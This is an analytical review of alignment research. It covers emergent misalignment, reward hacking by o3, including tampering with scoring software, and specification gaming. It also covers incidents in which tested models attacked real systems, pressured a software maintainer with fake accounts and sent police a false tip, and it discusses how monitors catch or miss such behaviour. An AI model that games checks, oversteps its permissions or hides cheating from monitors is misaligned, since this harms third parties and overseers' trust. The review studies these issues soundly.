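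On the multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller than in the earlier study. In conversations, both copies that had read documents behaved as well as the third or better, and on most tests they differed little. The copy that had read about bad behaviour even did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, though it did worse on blackmail. In tests where the models acted as agents, for instance by trying to solve impossible coding problems without cheating, the averages didn't differ significantly.

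OpenAI hypothesizes that reading about misbehaviour of either kind may make the issue more salient to a model, so that later training teaches good behaviour more easily. That would fit the experiment in which text from 4chan made a model easier to correct. But OpenAI warns that the models might instead have learned from the documents to recognize when they are being tested.

OpenAI's results may differ from Anthropic's because of the training that came after the documents. Anthropic then used examples of good conduct in conversation, which a concept of good conduct helps to explain. OpenAI's later training rewarded correct mathematics and working code, and such a concept helps little with either. In the simple model above, that training would have had little effect on g. The two companies also used different documents and models, so this may be only part of the reason.

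### When a simpler pattern fits too

A model can understand a value and still learn something shallower from examples of it. For example, if a patient keeps choosing doctors who explain treatments thoroughly, and all of them happen to be family doctors, an assistant could conclude that the patient wants thorough explanations or that the patient wants family doctors. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built thousands of cases like this for *Deep Value Benchmark*. They showed a model up to 40 of a user's choices, in which a deep value, such as justice, always went with a shallow feature, such as formal language. They then asked which option the same user would pick when the two were separated.

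Nine models followed the deep value only 30% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. They did no better with 40 examples than with 5. Telling the models to look for the deeper value raised the figure to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

Larger models followed the deep value slightly less often overall, by an average of 7 percentage points across five pairs of models from the same family. The smaller model did better in three of the five pairs. For Llama 3, the version with 8 billion parameters followed the deep value 37% of the time, compared with 24% for the version with 70 billion. All of these models were trained on a wide range of text, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of breadth.

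The benchmark's 30% average is less damning than it sounds. Both explanations fit the examples perfectly, so choosing the shallow one isn't really a mistake. The models were also predicting a stranger's choices from a prompt, with no training, and all nine are now old. But they could match options to values accurately when told which values were involved, so they had the relevant concepts but didn't infer from the examples which ones applied.

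The natural remedy is to vary the examples, as it was for the agent that ignored the coin. Another is to give the reasons along with the labels, as Anthropic did, but that won't work for a planner that can't understand them.

### Emergent misalignment

A general concept can also spread bad behaviour. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to say in unrelated conversations that AIs should enslave humans, and to give violent or illegal advice. It gave such answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

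The insecure code alone wasn't enough to cause this broad misbehaviour, which didn't appear when users in the training examples explicitly asked for the same code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply. A model that understands people can tell a teacher who demonstrates a flaw from an assistant who slips one in, so it can learn "I am the kind of assistant who harms users" from examples that never state it.

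The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that the figure was about 6% on a larger set of questions chosen in advance. Even 6% is a high rate of malicious answers to get from training on coding exercises.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the concept inside GPT-4o. They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler patterns and compared the patterns before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. One pattern that grew stronger responds mainly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it artificially made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. They explain this as the strengthened-concept mechanism in reverse.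 The model learns about villains in pretraining, and playing one makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely. Training therefore strengthens the villain persona, which also causes bad behaviour in other situations.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) later traced such patterns in four open models back to web text about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those texts didn't reliably make a model misbehave, but fine-tuning on questions and answers with the same content did. Apparently, a model learns what villains are like from text about them, and starts to behave like one when it is trained to answer questions as a villain would.

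*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) disputes the idea of an evil persona. It reports that a fine-tuned model misbehaves more on new prompts that are closer to the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and misbehaviour. It finds no single direction for misalignment that carries over from one fine-tuned model to another. The two accounts differ on whether the model adopts a character, but in both, what the model learned before fine-tuning affects where the bad behaviour spreads. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) supports this shared claim, finding that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

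How far bad behaviour spreads depends more on the kind of task than on the subject. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained models to misbehave in one of twelve combinations of subject and task. Training a model to give bad medical advice affected its financial advice more than its medical summaries. By that pattern, a planner trained to give the council harmful advice about buses would be more likely to give it harmful advice about housing than to write a misleading summary of a bus timetable.

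### Large models and narrow ones

Emergent misalignment is mostly stronger in more capable models. Betley and colleagues found rates of about 50% in GPT-4.1, 20% in GPT-4o and almost zero in weaker models. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, and only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned in both runs. Model size correlated with the strength of the effect at 0.67, so it accounts for a little under half of the variation.

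But small models can also show the effect. Betley and colleagues cite experiments with bad medical, financial and sports advice that produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, though the rate usually rose with size there too. Schreiber and Goldstein cite one study of models with up to 32 billion parameters in which the larger ones seemed less affected, but that result wasn't statistically significant. Plausibly, larger models connect insecure code to bad character more readily, while even small models can easily connect bad medical advice to it.

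Nobody has tried the same training on a model that never learned about people, but the mechanism gives a fairly clear prediction. If somebody fine-tuned Design A on plans that quietly strand passengers, its plans for other cities would strand passengers too. It wouldn't start lying to the council, as Design B might, because it has no concept of a liar for the training to strengthen.

Askin and colleagues offer a hint from a small artificial world in which they controlled everything a model had learned. Misalignment spread more broadly from tasks the model had learned well than from tasks it had learned poorly. However, "misaligned" there meant only the second of two arbitrary answers, so the result is about how learning spreads, not how models understand morality.

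A modest cap on generality probably wouldn't prevent emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues still found it in a model trained on little text about AI, but whose training text was full of human villains.

Broad concepts also make the damage easier to repair. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code, its misbehaviour almost vanished. Using the same number of examples of good health advice instead reduced misbehaviour to 0.5%, even though the original fault had been in code. Askin and colleagues found that good examples from almost any subject and task restored good behaviour. Design A would need corrected bus plans, because it could not make use of any other good examples.

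### Breadth or training method

Most of these experiments compare training methods, using models that had all learned from text on many subjects. They show that the effects of training spread further when it identifies a general concept, and that reasons, stories and implied intent can all help to do this. They don't show how much less the effects would spread in a model trained on fewer subjects. Only two experiments came close to testing that. Wynn and colleagues varied how closely a learner's representation of actions matched people's, and Tice and colleagues removed one subject from the training data. The first result favours human-like knowledge and the second favours leaving something out, so together they don't settle whether limiting generality would make alignment harder.

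The mechanism implies that a knowledge cap would limit the effects of both good and bad training, so the cap's value would depend on how good the training is. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models became visibly misaligned only when at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, so an occasional mistake in the planner's examples probably wouldn't make it act like a villain. But a villain pattern grew stronger when only 5% was bad, before any test of behaviour detected misalignment.

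Faulty rewards are harder to guard against than faulty examples, because a model can find the same loophole thousands of times. Betley and colleagues cite work in which training on reward hacking also led to broader misalignment. If Design B learns that cutting hourly buses improves its score, and understands that this is cheating, it could start to cheat elsewhere. Design A would cut the same buses without learning anything about cheating.

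Better training can prevent some of this without a cap. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they began to misbehave more widely. In five of seven affected runs, stopping training early kept at least 90% of the coding skill and avoided the wider misbehaviour entirely. Betley and colleagues had doubted that this would work, because the coding skill and the misbehaviour kept growing together in the 32-billion-parameter model they studied. Stopping early also requires somebody to test the planner on something besides bus routes, and a council that bought it only for that purpose may not think to do so.

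## Whether models act on the values they can state

An AI transit planner can carry good behaviour over to a new city and still cut the hourly buses there if that raises its score. Bensinger's thought experiment described a genie that understood a request but didn't care. Researchers can now look for the same gap between understanding and action in real models by asking a model what the user wants and comparing its answer with what it does.

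### Cheating that a model can recognize

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025, describes an early test of this kind. METR is a research organization that tests AI models on programming and research tasks and scores the results automatically. On some tasks, OpenAI's o3 tampered with the scoring software or took the answer from it instead of doing the work.

After o3 had produced a plan to cheat, METR asked it 10 times whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 said no every time. On another task, METR ran o3 20 times with each of several prompts and counted how often its first response included a plan to cheat. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs. Telling it not to cheat, or to solve the task the intended way, made almost no difference.

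The samples are small, so with 14 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 88%. The two results also come from different tasks, so they don't show that o3 would have admitted to cheating in all 14 runs. On some tasks, it reliably claimed that the user wanted it to cheat. METR adds that o3 could probably tell that the story about the scientists was contrived, and might act differently if it believed the stakes were real.

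Across METR's wider set of tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs, though METR may have missed some cases. On a smaller set of research tasks, o3 cheated more than 43 times as often, or in at least 30% of runs, and on one of those tasks it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that seeing the entire scoring program made cheating easier and may have given o3 the idea. The research tasks may also be harder.

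People who attempted METR's tasks earned more for higher scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated the way o3 did. They had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

### Three explanations

The agent that drove its boat in circles in CoastRunners didn't know what its designers wanted. METR thinks such ignorance can't explain what o3 did. A model might instead know what the user wants but have learned to pursue the score anyway, because of how it was rewarded in training. Or it might think the task is a game in which finding a loophole is part of the challenge. METR considers this especially plausible in cybersecurity tests, where the model is supposed to break into systems.

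The remedy depends on which of these explanations is right. If a model cheats because it lacks information about what the user wants, explaining this should stop it. If it cheats because it mistakes the task for a game, good evidence that the consequences are real should stop it. If it cheats because rewards trained it to pursue scores, neither remedy will help much, and developers will have to change the training.

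METR's instructions explained what the user wanted and had almost no effect, so ignorance is a poor explanation for o3's cheating on that task. The story about the scientists was a reasonable attempt to rule out the possibility that o3 was treating the task as a game, but a weak one if o3 didn't believe the story. Reward is therefore the most likely explanation. o3 received no reward for its scores in METR's tests, so it had presumably learned to cheat in training and kept doing so. METR points out that its tests are probably more like the exercises where developers reward models for high scores than the ones where they teach models to follow instructions.

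### What training for scores does

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, May 2026) tests the effect of reward more directly. The researchers built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something nobody intended. In one, a customer service agent has to give every customer a link for rating the conversation, and the researchers measured how much more often it left out the link with angry customers than with friendly ones. In another, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In a third, a model has to answer several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty, and the model can pass the check by making up an answer.

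Every leading model tested exploited the flaws at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models from 2025 did so least often.

The researchers also compared four open models with later versions given reasoning training, in which a model earns rewards for solving problems, mainly in mathematics and coding. In all four pairs, the later version exploited the flaws more often, by 32% to 170%. With increases of that size, a model that had exploited them in 10% of runs would do so in 13% to 27%. The increase averaged 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

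Each later version was built on the earlier one, so both had learned about people from much the same text. The later version presumably understood users at least as well, and it cheated more. This is some of the best evidence that the reward in training widens the gap between what a model understands and what it does. But part of the increase reflects ability, because some of the earlier versions couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The researchers also couldn't tell whether training rewarded cheating itself or taught a style of reasoning that leads to it.

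Instructions worked better here than they had with o3. Telling models not to use a particular loophole reduced cheating in every model except one that already cheated rarely, and it nearly eliminated invalid sales. Telling models to skip any task they couldn't solve reduced the rate of made-up answers to below 3% for every model except Grok 4, at 7%. Some of the original cheating may therefore have been confusion about what the task allowed. But a council can forbid only the loopholes it has thought of, which was also the problem with the Outcome Pump.

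Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings, thinks the problem could become catastrophic. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that at the event, Christiano and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called his method a temporary fix because it rewards a model for high scores without teaching it to want to help people. They warned that models are learning to game the grading. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if development continues as fast as possible.

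The experiments support Christiano's account of what training for scores does. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. The experiments are much weaker evidence for those odds, because o3's cheating was easy to notice and METR considered it fairly benign.

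### Stated values and everyday advice

A model can also depart from its stated values when it has no score to gain. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, collected 4,941 situations where someone wants advice. For each one, a model first stated whether the advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral toward each of ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. It then wrote the advice, and other models judged which values it promoted. The table shows how closely the stated values agreed with those judgments on 500 of the situations, where 1 would be a perfect match.

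| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Reasoning first slightly widened the gap between what models said and what they advised in three of the four models. Another measure in the study counts the steps between a model's stated stance on a value and the stance reflected in its advice, with "encourage" one step from neutral. Across the ten values, GPT-4o's gap totaled about 3.4 steps when it answered directly and 3.6 when it reasoned first.

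The gap is also less serious than it sounds. The study treats silence about a value as neutrality, so a model whose stated aim was to encourage security would count as inconsistent if it gave sensible advice that didn't mention security. Few people would say that model had acted against its values. The judging models also sometimes disagreed with human judges.

The researchers then tried to close the gap between GPT-4o's answers and its stated values. Correcting its reasoning before it answered barely helped, raising agreement from 0.43 to 0.44. Comparing its finished answers with its stated values and rewriting them raised agreement from 0.45 to 0.58. The rewriting program used nearly the same judge as the final scoring, which may have inflated the gain, but people who compared the answers also preferred the rewritten ones about two-thirds of the time, excluding ties. A council that wants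 its planner's routes to match the planner's stated values should therefore check the routes themselves.

### When a model decides that nobody is real

The game explanation became much more important in 2026, when models attacked real people and organizations during tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 cybersecurity tests on several models in July and found that agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

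Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated versions of the test, its justifications for this conclusion were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for models from other companies. This resembles o3 answering "no" ten times, except that people outside the test could have been hurt.

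Anthropic investigated four other incidents in which its models broke into real systems during tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic first reported that the models seemed to have believed their targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September 2026 because it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured carrying on.

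In its experiments with Mythos 5, researchers restarted the model partway through the incident and changed what it saw to make it clearer that it was on the real internet. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When researchers showed pieces of the original evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5 that weren't in the middle of the task, those copies were much more likely to recognize a real system.

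The copies all had the same knowledge, so ignorance can't explain the difference between them. Being partway through a task seems to have affected how the model interpreted the evidence. This makes the game explanation harder to separate from the reward explanation, because a model that has learned to finish tasks almost no matter what may conclude too easily that it is playing a game. Mythos 5 did give some weight to harm to real people, though, since it stopped when it was certain of that harm.

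Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, acted from something closer to simple ignorance. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, it sent the police a false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".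 The police system marked the tip as spam. Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the government processed.

Critics of a knowledge cap expect broad knowledge to fill the gaps in a list of prohibitions, and the false tip is evidence against that view. Haiku 4.5 failed to fill a gap that any sensible person would have filled. It may have regarded the form as practice material, but it could almost certainly have explained why people shouldn't invent evidence about a murder, and that knowledge did not prevent the false tip.

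### Which failures a cap would affect

A knowledge cap would make ignorance more common. It would not change the incentive to pursue reward, because Design A would cut the hourly buses for a better score just as Design B would.

The cap would reduce mistakes about what is real. A system that has never learned about tests or role-play can't wrongly conclude that the passengers are imaginary. It would also be unable to pressure a software maintainer as Mythos 5 did, the kind of harm Kumar and Garrabrant had in mind in 2019.

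But capping generality would also rule out two remedies that have worked, because neither can be used on a planner that has no concept of permission. Opus 4.7 responded to signs that it lacked permission, and other models cheated less when researchers told them in plain words what not to do.

A task cap could limit the consequences of the gap between what a model knows and what it does, though it wouldn't close that gap. A planner that can only return a map can't open an email account, even if it has read a lot about people. Anthropic believes the four incidents it investigated wouldn't have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended.

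### How much the gap matters

Most of the time, models don't cheat. How often they do matters in the earlier example of 100 cities, in which Design A strands 100 people in each. If Design B ignored its understanding in 70% of cities, the rate at which o3 planned to cheat on the scientists' task, it would have to strand about 143 people in each of those cities to do as much harm as Design A. If it did so in only 0.7%, it would have to strand more than 14,000 in each. Both rates are METR's figures for o3, so a defender of a cap can cite one and a critic the other.

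The low figure may somewhat understate the model's tendency to cheat, because in some runs it may have had no chance to do so. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings about its Mythos Preview model, reports that the model got round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. Over a million responses, that could still mean almost 100 cases.

A model that can identify its own cheating can at least be useful to its overseers, whereas asking Design A about its cheating would achieve nothing. Suppose 70 of every 100 plans involve cheating, and the planner reports 90% of them when the council asks. The council can then reject those 63 plans, leaving 30 honest ones and 7 that cheat. The share of bad plans falls from 70% to 19%, even though the planner gives passengers no more weight than before.

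Overseers can also read a model's written reasoning. In a trial with OpenAI, METR used a program to search o3's reasoning and answers in 2,752 past exchanges for signs of cheating. OpenAI gave METR the 15 most suspicious cases, and METR confirmed that the program had correctly identified reasoning about cheating.

That openness may not last. METR warns that developers who penalize a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor can't see. It suggests fixing the loophole in the score instead. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers, so what a model admits may depend on who it thinks will see it. One of Anthropic's monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Anthropic's monitors for blocking dangerous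 actions in real time did reliably catch this kind of behaviour. Christiano says in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) that models can notice that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

Better training has reduced the gap between the values models state and how they act, without limiting what they know. In a simulated version of one of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic attributes at least part of the improvement to changes in training, because it found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning. The 30% figure is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

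A model that misbehaves less often can still be more dangerous if it does more damage each time. If each harmful action became about 2.7 times as damaging, that would cancel out a drop in the rate of misbehavior from 80% to 30%. This could easily happen, because more capable models can do more, and people give well-behaved models more access. Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 18% to 25% of one set of coding tests, compared with 40% to 48% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic still warned early users of Mythos Preview about deploying it unmonitored. Limiting a model's skill or its access to other systems would reduce that damage more directly than limiting what it knows about people.
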